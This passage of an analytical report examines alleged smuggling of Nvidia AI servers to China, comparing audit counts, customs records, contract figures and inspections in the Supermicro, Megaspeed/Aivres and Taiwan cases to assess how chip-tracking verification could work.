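The rush in those few weeks was plausibly an attempt to get ahead of new US export restrictions due to start on 13 May 2025. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) quotes messages from the indictment in which Liaw urges Company-1 to speed up its orders before that date.

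Part of this is no longer just an allegation, because Sun has pleaded guilty. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), which relays Reuters, he admitted four counts on 8 October 2026, for conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. (EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to 12 November.) The plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, since a conspiracy requires more than one person, but it does not establish who else took part or how many servers went to China. No court has yet tested the remaining allegations, though Liaw's trial may settle some of them, since Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him to.

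### Who counted to 2,107

Two accounts of the August audit differ on where the number came from. Gerut, citing the indictment, reports that Sun texted Liaw that the audit had run smoothly and had included 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded the count. Both could be right if the team wrote down a total and Sun passed it on. But Gerut's account is more specific, and if the text message is the only basis for the number, it is a figure a broker sent to a sales executive.

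At least one auditor seems to have seen only images of the servers, supplied by Sun, who had an interest in the result. According to KION, a Californian broadcaster, Sun allegedly sent the photos and videos while the auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 paid for. Other auditors may have walked through the warehouses, so the count need not depend entirely on Sun's pictures.

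Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, also a Supermicro employee, to carry out an earlier audit in late 2024.

The unit the audit counted is a little uncertain, because Gerut writes "units" and EconoTimes writes "servers". If each unit was a server with eight GPUs, the audit accounted for 16,856 GPUs.

The prosecutors' statements are no more precise about quantity. In the national press release, James Barnacle, who heads the FBI's New York office, referred to "hundreds of servers". In the New York prosecutors' version, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the same sentence has "significant quantities" instead. Both versions give the scheme's size in dollars, which is a poor guide to the number of chips for the same reasons as an assembler's revenue.

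### How many servers there should have been

An auditor who finds 2,107 servers needs to know how many there should be. Company-1 claimed to be the final user, so it should have had as many servers as it had received, less any losses.

The prices give a rough estimate of the expected count. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 GPUs. The table assumes that each server had eight GPUs and cost $300,000 to $500,000.

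| | Value | Servers | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought by Company-1, 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion | 5,000–8,300 | 40,000–67,000 |
| Allegedly sent to China, late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million | 1,000–1,700 | 8,200–13,600 |
| Counted in August 2025 | $630 million–$1.05 billion | 2,107 | 16,856 |

On these assumptions, the count covered between a quarter and two fifths of the servers Company-1 bought over the two years. If Company-1 had bought only 2,107 servers, their average price would have to have been about $1.2 million.

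Some of the gap may exist because Supermicro delivered part of the total after August, or because the audit covered only certain orders. Company-1 could have claimed that the rest were already running in data centres. Chang allegedly helped to produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary that cites the indictment. But an auditor with Supermicro's delivery records could have asked where each remaining server was and then visited a few.

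It is also odd that the servers were in warehouses. A cloud company earns nothing from a server in storage, and the server loses value every month as newer models come out. A genuine buyer with roughly a billion dollars of AI servers would presumably hurry to install them.

Supermicro's sales records contained another warning. Gerut reports that Company-1 was its eleventh-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue. Supermicro's fiscal year ends in June, so if the $2.5 billion figure is right, Company-1 must have spent about $2.4 billion with Supermicro in the following eighteen months. Fast growth was common among AI companies at the time and proves nothing by itself, but it does justify a closer look at the customer. Supermicro's compliance team apparently agreed, because it put holds on shipments as the orders grew.

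### Labels and working chips

At best, the August count showed how many correctly labeled objects were at three sites on a particular day, but not whether they contained working GPUs or the same GPUs that Supermicro had shipped.

An auditor could have checked this fairly easily by choosing some servers at random, switching them on and comparing their GPUs' identifying numbers with those in the factory's test log.

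The sample need not be large. If one server in twenty is not genuine, a random sample of 58 out of 2,107 would expose the problem about 95% of the time, because the chance that all 58 are genuine is about 0.95 to the power of 58, or 5%. If none of the servers is genuine, testing one is enough. The auditors have to choose the sample themselves and be in the building when someone switches the servers on. They would also need power, because an eight-GPU server draws roughly ten kilowatts and a warehouse may not have suitable connections. They could bring a generator or take the chosen servers to a test bench under guard, which would be a small inconvenience compared with the value of the goods.

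A sample of this kind would have been much better evidence than a full count of labels. It would still have missed servers that Company-1 never declared, so the auditors would have needed the delivery records as well.

### The government's visit in December

BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, sent an inspector to Company-1 in December 2025 for a "post-shipment verification", a visit to confirm that exported goods are with the declared buyer. The Justice Department did not explain the visit when it announced the March charges. BIS may have chosen Company-1 routinely, or it may have had a tip. If it had a tip, nobody's server count contributed much to the discovery.

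It is also unclear whether the visit fooled the inspector. Prosecutors describe an attempt to pass the inspection, and EconoTimes reports that surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others preparing for it the day before, on 18 December. Supermicro (2026) said in a letter to stakeholders that the scheme had deceived federal authorities as well as its own compliance team, though the company has an interest in showing that it was not the only one deceived. If investigators already had the recordings when the inspector arrived, the visit would have confirmed a suspicion. Otherwise, a government official may have made the same mistake as the company's auditors four months earlier.

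Either way, the visit came about seven months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left for China. An inspector who arrives that late can establish that chips are missing but has little chance of recovering them.

### Supermicro's controls

In an earlier case, Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003. Gerut notes the resemblance to the China allegations and puts the fines and settlements with three government departments at $150,000, $125,400 and $179,327. The company set up an in-house export control programme before it was charged, and prosecutors wrote in their sentencing memo that the fines were "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes".

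Supermicro's later difficulties were mostly about accounting. The Nasdaq stock exchange suspended trading in its shares in 2018 and delisted it in 2019. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, brought accounting charges against the company and its former finance chief, and fined the finance chief $50,000, according to Gerut. Liaw left after the 2018 scandal, returned as an adviser in 2021 and was back on the board by December 2023.

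In August 2024, Hindenburg Research, a firm that bet on falling share prices, published a report on Supermicro that described "glaring accounting red flags", according to CFO Dive. The company's auditor, EY, resigned that October. An internal investigation found no evidence of wrongdoing in the accounts, and Supermicro hired another auditor, BDO. Supermicro's compliance team began the first audit of Company-1 at about the same time.

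This poor record is only indirect evidence about the server count. A financial auditor checks whether sales are real, and these were, because Company-1 ordered servers, received them and paid. Even excellent accounting controls would probably have let the sales through, and catching the alleged diversion was the job of export compliance.

The compliance team seems to have noticed the warning signs. Besides the holds and audits at Company-1, it put a hold on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the superseding indictment and news reports. Nvidia stopped its own sales to Megaspeed months later, in either June or October 2025, depending on the account.

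Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on behalf of Shao, and texted him that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Shao allegedly financed such purchases and coordinated shipment to China. Megaspeed has said its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal inquiry.

If that order went through, it may have involved more than 8,000 GPUs. Even the most careful audit of Company-1's warehouses could not have found them missing, because the servers would have been on another customer's account.

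Supermicro says it was a victim. Its independent directors opened an investigation with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. In August 2026 the company said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. That statement does not cover Liaw, who was a senior leader until March. The company fired several employees after the investigation, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation into $2.5 billion China AI chip*. That may mean that more people were involved than prosecutors have charged, though companies also fire people for carelessness.

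Rybicki, a compliance expert, told Fortune (2026) that there had "obviously" been serious compliance failures, given the scale of the scheme described in the indictment, and that the compliance function had apparently not detected it. This is a little hard on the compliance team, whose holds show that it suspected something. The August count probably made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

### What Nvidia could see

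Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two committees of the House of Representatives on 2 December 2026 that Nvidia had blocked several prospective Supermicro deals after looking into who would buy the servers. This comes from Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026), a blog's summary of a CNBC report on a closed interview. Teter also said that the earliest internal concern he could recall about diversion to China "probably" involved Supermicro. He tentatively dated that concern to 2025 and did not think it was the Liaw case.

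His evidence suggests that a chip supplier can investigate its customers' customers and refuse to sell because of what it finds. It is less clear how well Nvidia does this. The several blocked deals could have involved a few dozen servers or several thousand, and Company-1 still bought $2.5 billion worth. Nvidia has also disclosed that the outcomes of some whistleblower reports about a former executive did not reach the right people inside the company. Its board is investigating that executive's relationship with a former Supermicro executive, along with possible export violations.

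*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang told senators Nvidia finds diversion hard to control because the leakage probably comes from its "customer's customer's customer". That fits the alleged route, in which Supermicro was Nvidia's customer, Company-1 was Supermicro's, and the buyers in China were Company-1's. Nvidia could investigate Company-1 before a sale, but it would have had to investigate Company-1's customers to find the people who allegedly received the servers.

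### Assembly, sales or the check on the buyer

Supermicro built and shipped the servers, and Company-1 took delivery. Prosecutors do not allege that Supermicro's factories miscounted anything. In the stock balance, Supermicro's figures add up and the shipper-receiver difference is zero, but Company-1's closing stock figure is false.

An assembler's usual incentive to notice missing GPUs did not help here, because Company-1 paid for everything and Supermicro lost nothing when the servers went elsewhere.

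If the allegations are true, the failure began with the sales staff. Liaw was responsible for business development and sat on the board, and he and Chang allegedly got compliance holds removed. The check on the buyer was weak partly because the company that profited from the sales also ran the audits, and its managers could influence who carried them out. An agreement between governments could avoid this by accepting an assembler's shipping count but having someone else check the buyer.

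Counts at assembly are not necessarily safe from falsification. In 2024 and 2025, Supermicro could sell these servers to buyers in parts of Southeast Asia without a US licence, so anyone diverting them had no need to falsify the factory's records. If an agreement required every GPU to be tracked to a declared data centre, accurate shipping records would expose a diversion, and a manager with the authority to override compliance holds would have a motive to alter them. Supermicro could guard against this by giving an outside body a copy of each server's test log before shipment, so that any later change could be detected.

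An agreement would also depend partly on the assembler's test logs. Nvidia knew which GPUs it had sold to Supermicro, but probably not which of them went into Company-1's servers. An inspector who switched on a server in one of those warehouses would have needed Supermicro's records to know which eight GPUs should be inside.

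## Megaspeed and Aivres: three sets of records compared

The audit of Supermicro's customer produced one number, and there is no independent figure to check it against. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose orders Supermicro's compliance team had put on hold, is better documented. Customs officers recorded its imports, Nvidia counted its partners' sales to it, and Nvidia's staff visited its sites. The three resulting counts differ by tens of thousands of GPUs. Had they agreed, they would have been good evidence that outsiders can follow chips from a server maker to a buyer.

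Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a repost of a New York Times investigation. It rents out computing power, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba is a customer at many of its sites. US rules largely allowed such rentals until November 2026, as long as the chips stayed outside China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that it was the hidden buyer behind one order.

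### What each count covers

| Records | What they count | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records | GPUs entering Malaysia and Indonesia | At least 136,000, worth $4.6 billion | 2023 to November 2025 |
| Nvidia's partner-sales count | GPUs that server makers and other partners sold to Megaspeed | Total unpublished; reportedly 50,000 too low | End date unpublished |
| Nvidia's site visits | Blackwell GPUs in data centres | A few thousand | Before mid-December 2025 |
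| Nvidia's warehouse checks | Hardware in storage | Number unpublished | Announced by December 2025 |

All four rows come from Bloomberg's reporting. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* summarises the customs figures and the visits. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the later finding about partner sales.

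The customs total leaves out imports by Megaspeed's companies in Singapore and Thailand, while Nvidia's partner-sales count presumably covered every country. But the customs total could count a server twice if it entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia.

Other published totals should not be mixed with these. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases at $4.8 billion, but that total covers June 2024 to February 2026 and includes all equipment containing Nvidia technology. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, dates the $4.6 billion to 2022–2025, though Megaspeed only started in 2023. The $200 million difference between the two totals therefore does not measure Megaspeed's purchases in the winter of 2025–26.

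### What the contract records add

Megaspeed's internal contract approvals help clarify the units. Reuters reviewed 110 of them from 2024 and 2025 and published the largest, which appear in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The table shows the main orders that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed with Aivres, a server maker in California. The GPU figures assume eight GPUs per server and 72 per GB300 "module".

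| Order | Value | Units | GPUs | Price per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | $578 million | 2,362 | 18,896 | $30,600 |
| H100 servers | $265 million | 1,088 | 8,704 | $30,400 |
| H200 servers | $547 million | 2,248 | 17,984 | $30,400 |
| H200 servers | $199 million | 818 | 6,544 | $30,400 |
| GB300 "modules" | $804 million | 249 | 17,928 | $44,800 |
| Total | $2.39 billion | | 70,056 | $34,200 |

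Each GB300 "module" here costs $3.2 million, so it must be a whole rack. The same records include a $445 million agreement for 2,248 "computing modules" at about $198,000 each, which must be ordinary servers. Converting both kinds of module to chips at the same rate would make one of the counts wrong by a factor of nine.

One of the H200 orders was also for 2,248 servers. Megaspeed probably bought those servers from Aivres and then rented them to a customer. If so, adding the two entries counts nearly 18,000 GPUs twice.

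That is one reason to ignore the headline total of $13.3 billion, which is almost three times the customs figure. The total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals. Some of the deals were between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, such as a $44 million agreement for 200 H200 servers.

Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment or whether the parties had obtained any US export licences they needed. According to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), the documents do not show hardware reaching China, and they leave unclear who ultimately used the computing power and whether Chinese companies accessed it over the internet. They are evidence of what Megaspeed agreed to buy and from whom, but not of where the hardware is.

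Still, the prices make it almost certain that the customs figure is a count of GPU packages rather than dies, so it can be compared with the number of GPUs that Nvidia's staff saw. The customs total works out at $33,800 per GPU, close to the average in the contracts. More than half of the imported GPUs were Blackwells, which have two dies each. If the compilers had counted dies, each Blackwell would have cost around $74,000, far more than Megaspeed agreed to pay for the newer GB300 generation.

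### The 50,000 GPUs missing from Nvidia's count

Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found the count 50,000 short. Stanciuc reports the shortfall but not the totals used to calculate it, so any figure for Nvidia's count is a guess. If the shortfall is measured against all 136,000 imports, Nvidia's count would be about 86,000.

However, the records may cover different periods. In May 2025, US investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). If Nvidia answered within a few months, its count could not have included 17,544 GPUs that arrived in November. Without them, the customs total is about 118,000 and Nvidia's figure would be about 68,000.

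Timing could explain the whole shortfall. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, ahead of a US permit system for Southeast Asia that the Trump administration later scrapped. At least 50,000 Blackwells arrived before the November batch, most of them by about June. If Nvidia relied on partners' reports up to the end of March, it would have missed nearly all of these chips.

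If Nvidia counted superchip boards, which hold two Blackwells each, and Bloomberg compared that count with a count of GPUs, the difference in units would not quite explain the gap. The H100 and H200 orders in the contract records account for about 52,000 of the imports, if they all arrived, which leaves at most 84,000 Blackwells. Counting all of those as boards would understate the number of GPUs by up to 42,000.

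Or Nvidia's count may have left out a partner's sales. If Aivres did not report the four H100 and H200 orders, the count would be 52,128 short.

Two different explanations give a number close to 50,000, and there may be others. A round total cannot distinguish between them, but a list of serial numbers could do so quickly. If the missing GPUs were all Blackwells from April and May, the likely cause would be timing, and if they were all H100s and H200s from Aivres, the likely cause would be a missing report.

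Whatever its cause, this shortfall is evidence that Nvidia did not know where tens of thousands of its chips had gone, but it is weak evidence of diversion. If someone steals chips on the way to a buyer, the sender reports more than the receiver does. Here the shipper-receiver difference has the opposite sign, because customs recorded more GPUs arriving than Nvidia recorded its partners selling.

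Yet Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, confirmed under oath that the company can see its server makers' customers, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's summary also records that he did not know whether even fifty unaccounted-for Blackwells would have made Nvidia suspect diversion. Fifty is small next to 50,000, but an inspector counting exact units would want an explanation for even one missing chip.

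### Where the Blackwells were

The gap between the imports and the site visits is more worrying, because it concerns chips that had already reached Megaspeed. The comparison below uses only Blackwells because the published figure for the visits covers no other chips.

| Blackwell GPUs | Number |
|---|---|
| Imported before November 2025 | At least 50,000 |
| Imported in November 2025 | 17,544 |
| Seen in data centres | A few thousand |
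| Seen in warehouses | Unpublished |
| Shipped onward, returned or scrapped | Unpublished |

Nvidia may have visited before the November batch arrived, so it is fairer to leave that batch out. If "a few thousand" means no more than 5,000, at least 45,000 Blackwells were not in the data centres Nvidia visited.

Double counting at the border could explain a small part of this. The contract records include an Indonesian project for 625 systems. If those were eight-GPU Blackwell servers that had passed through Malaysia, the customs total would be too high by 5,000 GPUs.

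Many more of the missing Blackwells could be in warehouses. If they were all in NVL72 racks, 45,000 would fill 625 racks. At two square metres per crated rack, they would take up 1,250 square metres, which would fit in a single ordinary warehouse.

Switching them on would be much harder. Each rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 625 of them need about 75 megawatts, not counting cooling. Megaspeed seems to have been looking for about that much power. Its records include a May 2025 agreement for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia and a proposed deal, dated August, for another 100 megawatts during 2026. Megaspeed's situation in late 2025 is consistent with buying chips early to beat a deadline and then waiting for electricity.

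Its customer Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, also had a reason to want the machines running. The records list refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440, under an agreement that runs to March 2028. If the two entries cover different systems, that would be about 76,000 Blackwells, at 72 GPUs per system. Apex's records of the computing power it received would be another useful check, unless Apex was involved in diversion. The US put Apex on the Entity List together with Megaspeed in November 2026, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips.

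### Nvidia's assurances

Nvidia said it found no evidence of diversion. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". In mid-December it said it had identified "substantially" all the products its partners had sent. An Nvidia official said staff had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the number in storage matched the number missing.

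That omission matters because Nvidia also compared the chips it found with what its partners had shipped. If its count of partner sales was still 50,000 short, it could have accounted for every chip on its list without ever looking for the other 50,000.

The list of sites was unreliable as well. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the discrepancy. Megaspeed may have moved its machines after the visit, or rented the space in another company's name. But if the two operators never held Megaspeed hardware, Nvidia gave the government a false account of where it had counted.

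At one site, Nvidia's staff could not open the crates. Teter testified that Megaspeed had told Nvidia that the Malaysian government was conducting its own inspection (Inquisitr, *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'*, 2026). But Jensen Huang told senators that Megaspeed was "unwilling" to let Nvidia look inside some of the boxes (Forlini, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*, 2026). Teter acknowledged that Nvidia had not physically verified every GPU and could not rule out diversion on a small scale or at a later date.

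The US Commerce Department also visited to check on Megaspeed's goods in late 2024, and US agents visited with Singapore officials for a check in June 2025, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Neither government has published how many GPUs it found. Malaysia's trade ministry said in late 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations, but a year later it stressed that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, according to The Star's *Miti says it has never cleared Megaspeed or subsidiary Speedmatrix* (2026).

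Some evidence besides the missing counts also points to diversion. A 2024 investor presentation by Megaspeed described a very large Nvidia cluster in "a specific area", without naming it. Investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding advertising jobs near Shanghai for work on restricted Nvidia GPUs. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show how many chips may have been diverted.

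Records of goods leaving Southeast Asia would not settle the matter either. C4ADS searched trade data from 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At $30,000 each, that is about 450 GPUs. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggling into China over a similar period is 290,000 H100 equivalents, so customs data must miss or fail to label nearly all of it. The absence of a recorded shipment from Megaspeed to China is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

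Storage is probably the best explanation for most of the 45,000 Blackwells, given the rush to buy and the shortage of power. But several thousand could have gone to China without contradicting any published figure. Nobody outside Nvidia and the governments involved can narrow down how many did until someone publishes the warehouse count, preferably with serial numbers.

### 17,544 chips after the stop

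In November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, according to the Malaysian trade records that Stanciuc describes. By every account, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then.

Accounts of when Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list range from June to October 2025. The Commerce and Justice departments and a company spokesman said June, while Huang told the Senate it was July. Teter, who ordered the block, said that he was "only sure that we did it in October", after the dispute over the crates. He also said that Nvidia had not told the government it was June, and suggested that officials might have read that date in the press. Teter's account is more specific and he gave it under oath, so October seems more likely, though Nvidia may have taken some informal step earlier.

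The November chips very likely belong to the order for 249 GB300 racks that Speedmatrix placed with Aivres in July 2025. The import works out at $44,860 per GPU and the order at $44,850. The numbers of GPUs are also close:

17,928 ordered − 17,544 imported = 384

Those 384 GPUs would fill five and a third racks. The import isn't a whole number of racks either, at 243 racks and 12 loose trays, so Aivres may have shipped some trays separately, or the compilers may have missed a few entries. The remaining trays could have arrived in December. This is the closest match between records in the case, with a difference of about 2%, because both records cover one product, one buyer and a period of a few months.

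If Aivres did supply these chips, it could have bought the GPUs months earlier and had them on the assembly line when Nvidia blocked the buyer, which would explain how they could arrive after Nvidia's stop. Teter also testified that Nvidia does not automatically tell server makers when it adds a company to the no-sell list, so Aivres may not have known. Nothing public indicates that Nvidia tried to stop the delivery.

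If the block began in June, Aivres accepted an $804 million order from a company that Aivres's own supplier had already cut off. If it began in October, the order was unremarkable when Aivres took it, and the racks were probably nearly ready to ship. Nvidia's spokesman said the Commerce Department had since allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but $787 million worth of new GPUs is hard to describe as spare parts.

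An agreement that required chip designers to stop supplying a forbidden buyer would have the same gap unless it also required assemblers to report and withhold the finished and half-finished racks they had for that buyer. With output at about 1,000 racks a week, even a month's delay could let many chips reach the buyer.

### Aivres and its owners

Aivres supplied about half of Megaspeed's imported GPUs, going by the contract figures and assuming it filled the orders. Aivres's records would therefore be the obvious place to look for the missing GPUs.

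Aivres sent Southeast Asian buyers at least $5.6 billion worth of technology from April 2024 to February 2026, including more than $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips. Asia Times takes these figures from a New York Times investigation based on shipping records. At $45,000 per GPU, the Blackwell portion would be about 67,000 GPUs, though racks also contain other expensive parts, and earlier Blackwells may have been cheaper.

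Megaspeed was not the only buyer. An Indonesian telecommunications company, Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, bought 32 GB200 racks from Aivres, or 2,304 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. A much larger plan involved ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A Southeast Asian firm called Aolani Cloud was to install about 500 Aivres systems for it in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 chips, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). (The article's headline summary calls them B300 chips and its text calls them B200s.)

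Reports differ on what happened to the exports. IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) states that the Blackwell servers went from Southeast Asia to China. Asia Times, drawing on the same investigation, states only that Chinese customers ended up using the servers, which they could do by renting them remotely while the hardware stayed in Malaysia. It adds that the Wall Street Journal had reported that some Aivres-built servers were physically diverted. The difference matters for a count of chips by country, and the weaker claim, that Chinese customers used the servers, is safer to apply to the full $3 billion.

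Suspicion of Aivres comes mainly from its connection to Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023. IANS reports that Inspur's California business then changed its name to Aivres but kept its offices and staff. An August 2023 filing by Inspur's listed company still described Aivres as a wholly owned subsidiary, but the next annual report did not mention it. By November 2025, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that Inspur held a 33% stake.

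Aivres does not publish its ownership, so the 33% is uncertain and the owners of the other 67% are unknown. Some Chinese commentators claim that a state-owned company, China Greatwall Technology, now controls all of it, but they have cited no official announcement.

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS launched in September 2025, would probably not apply to Aivres. It extends export restrictions to foreign companies that listed firms own by 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Inspur's one-third stake is too small, unless it controls at least another 17% through other companies. Aivres is also an American company, and the rule as Asia Times describes it applies to foreign ones. A sale from Nvidia to a server maker in California is not an export in the ordinary sense, so the rule might not have stopped it even if Inspur had owned a majority of Aivres.

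BIS guidance from May 2026, by contrast, requires chipmakers to get a licence before selling advanced computing products to any company whose ultimate parent is in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the company itself is. With a 33% shareholder, Aivres might have no Chinese parent in this sense, but if China Greatwall really owns it, the guidance would seem to apply. Whether it does depends on who owns Aivres, which the company has kept private.

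Aivres was not on the Entity List in early September 2026 and was not among the seven companies, including Megaspeed, that BIS added in November. It therefore seems free to build and export servers under the same licensing rules as other American firms. But it may soon have few Nvidia chips to build with. AsiaOne reported on 1 December that an Nvidia spokesman said the company had no plans to sell to Aivres and was finishing a review of the firm.

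### Who decides which assemblers may report

At present, Nvidia largely decides which firms may assemble its chips. It supplied Aivres for years after Inspur went on the Entity List and then chose to stop without any public change in Aivres's legal status. Its judgement of buyers has also been uneven. Megaspeed's ownership and lack of revenue raised no concern when Nvidia reviewed it as a customer, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). As of November 2026, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, more than a year after Nvidia says it cut off sales to the firm.

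Customers also want to influence which companies assemble their servers. When US officials were drafting security conditions for H200 sales to China, the prospective Chinese buyers asked them to add two server makers, Maginfra and New Matrix, to the approved manufacturers, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The buyers may have just preferred those suppliers, but choosing the assembler would also let them choose which company writes the shipping record.

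A single government would be a poor judge of assemblers for an international agreement. Washington might reject any assembler with a Chinese shareholder, and Beijing could just as reasonably reject Supermicro, whose co-founder is facing trial, or any firm that depends on US licences. If each side could veto the other's assemblers, few might be left. Political superiors can also put pressure on national agencies. YAC News reports that in 2025 BIS investigators had to clear all contact with Nvidia about Megaspeed through a political appointee, though it is unclear whether this affected the case.

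An agreement could remove part of the difficulty by separating the duty to report from the decision to trust the report. Every firm that handles accelerators would have to declare its accelerators and its owners, and inspectors would decide how often to visit based on who the owners are. A firm like Aivres would get more inspections, perhaps with an inspector permanently at the loading dock, while a firm without such ownership ties might get only an occasional check. Excluding Aivres from the reporting system while it still held chips would be the worst choice, because its test logs may be the only list of which GPUs went into half of Megaspeed's machines.

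Those logs are at risk if Aivres loses its supplier and shuts down its Nvidia business. The agreement should require a firm that leaves the trade to hand over its records and let inspectors count any GPUs left in its stockroom.

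## Distributors and resellers: the Taiwan case of 130 servers

Unlike Aivres, many firms that sell servers don't build them, so they have no test logs to hand over. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, brought charges over 130 Supermicro servers that passed through such firms. The buyer had declared that the servers would run in a rented server room in Taiwan. Prosecutors allege that 74 went to China instead, and customs officers stopped the other 56.

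The Taiwan case is much smaller than the American case involving Supermicro's Southeast Asian customer. But prosecutors have given an exact number of servers for almost every step, so it is a better test of whether an assembler's count can be right even when the chips go missing.

### How a server reaches a buyer through traders

Manufacturers sell part of their output to distributors to avoid running accounts for thousands of small customers. A large distributor buys in bulk, keeps stock in its own warehouses and gives credit to the resellers it supplies. A local reseller is usually a much smaller firm that finds a customer first and then orders the machine. The server often ships straight to the customer, and in that case the reseller appears on two invoices but never handles the server.

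Stock held for resale has no final user yet, so nobody can say where it will end up. Distributors probably hold AI servers this way less often than laptops, since a machine worth several hundred thousand dollars loses value while it sits unsold.

Electronics distribution contracts commonly require the distributor to send the manufacturer regular point-of-sale reports listing what it sold. Each line typically gives a product code, quantity, date and buyer, and sometimes serial numbers. A second report lists the remaining stock. Manufacturers use both reports to forecast demand and calculate rebates, and they often keep the right to audit them.

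Together, the reports provide nearly all the figures needed for a distributor's stock balance. If a distributor bought 40 servers and reports 30 sold and 10 in stock, the manufacturer can compare the total with its own shipments and send someone to count the 10. But it has to rely on the distributor to say who bought the other 30, and the named buyer may be another reseller. Distributors also have an ordinary commercial reason to be vague, because a manufacturer that learns who the good customers are could sell to them directly. Where a discount depends on the type of customer, a reseller has a reason to name one who qualifies.

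### 130 servers, 1,040 GPUs

Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a wire report on the prosecutors' statement, divides the order into three transactions. The GPU figures below assume eight per server.

| Transaction | Servers | GPUs | Alleged outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 16 | Reached China along with the second lot |
| Second | 64 | 512 | Reached China |
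| Third | 64 | 512 | 8 servers (64 GPUs) reached China; customs stopped 56 (448 GPUs) |
| Total | 130 | 1,040 | 74 servers (592 GPUs) reached China |

Of the 66 servers in the first two lots, 50 went through Indonesia and 16 went directly to China, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. The eight from the third lot went to Japan and then Hong Kong.

Prosecutors identified the GPU as Nvidia's B300, but press accounts do not give the server's model number. *GPU SuperServer AS -8126GS-NB3RT*, a Supermicro datasheet for one of its B300 servers, lists eight GPUs. Eight is also the usual number for this kind of server, so converting at eight GPUs per server is probably right.

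The headlines differ on whether there are eight or nine defendants. Taipei Times (2026) reports that eight people face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the exports, and a ninth is charged in a related case about money taken from the distributor. The defendants were still awaiting an outcome in December, when EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* described the allegations again.

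### The firms in the chain

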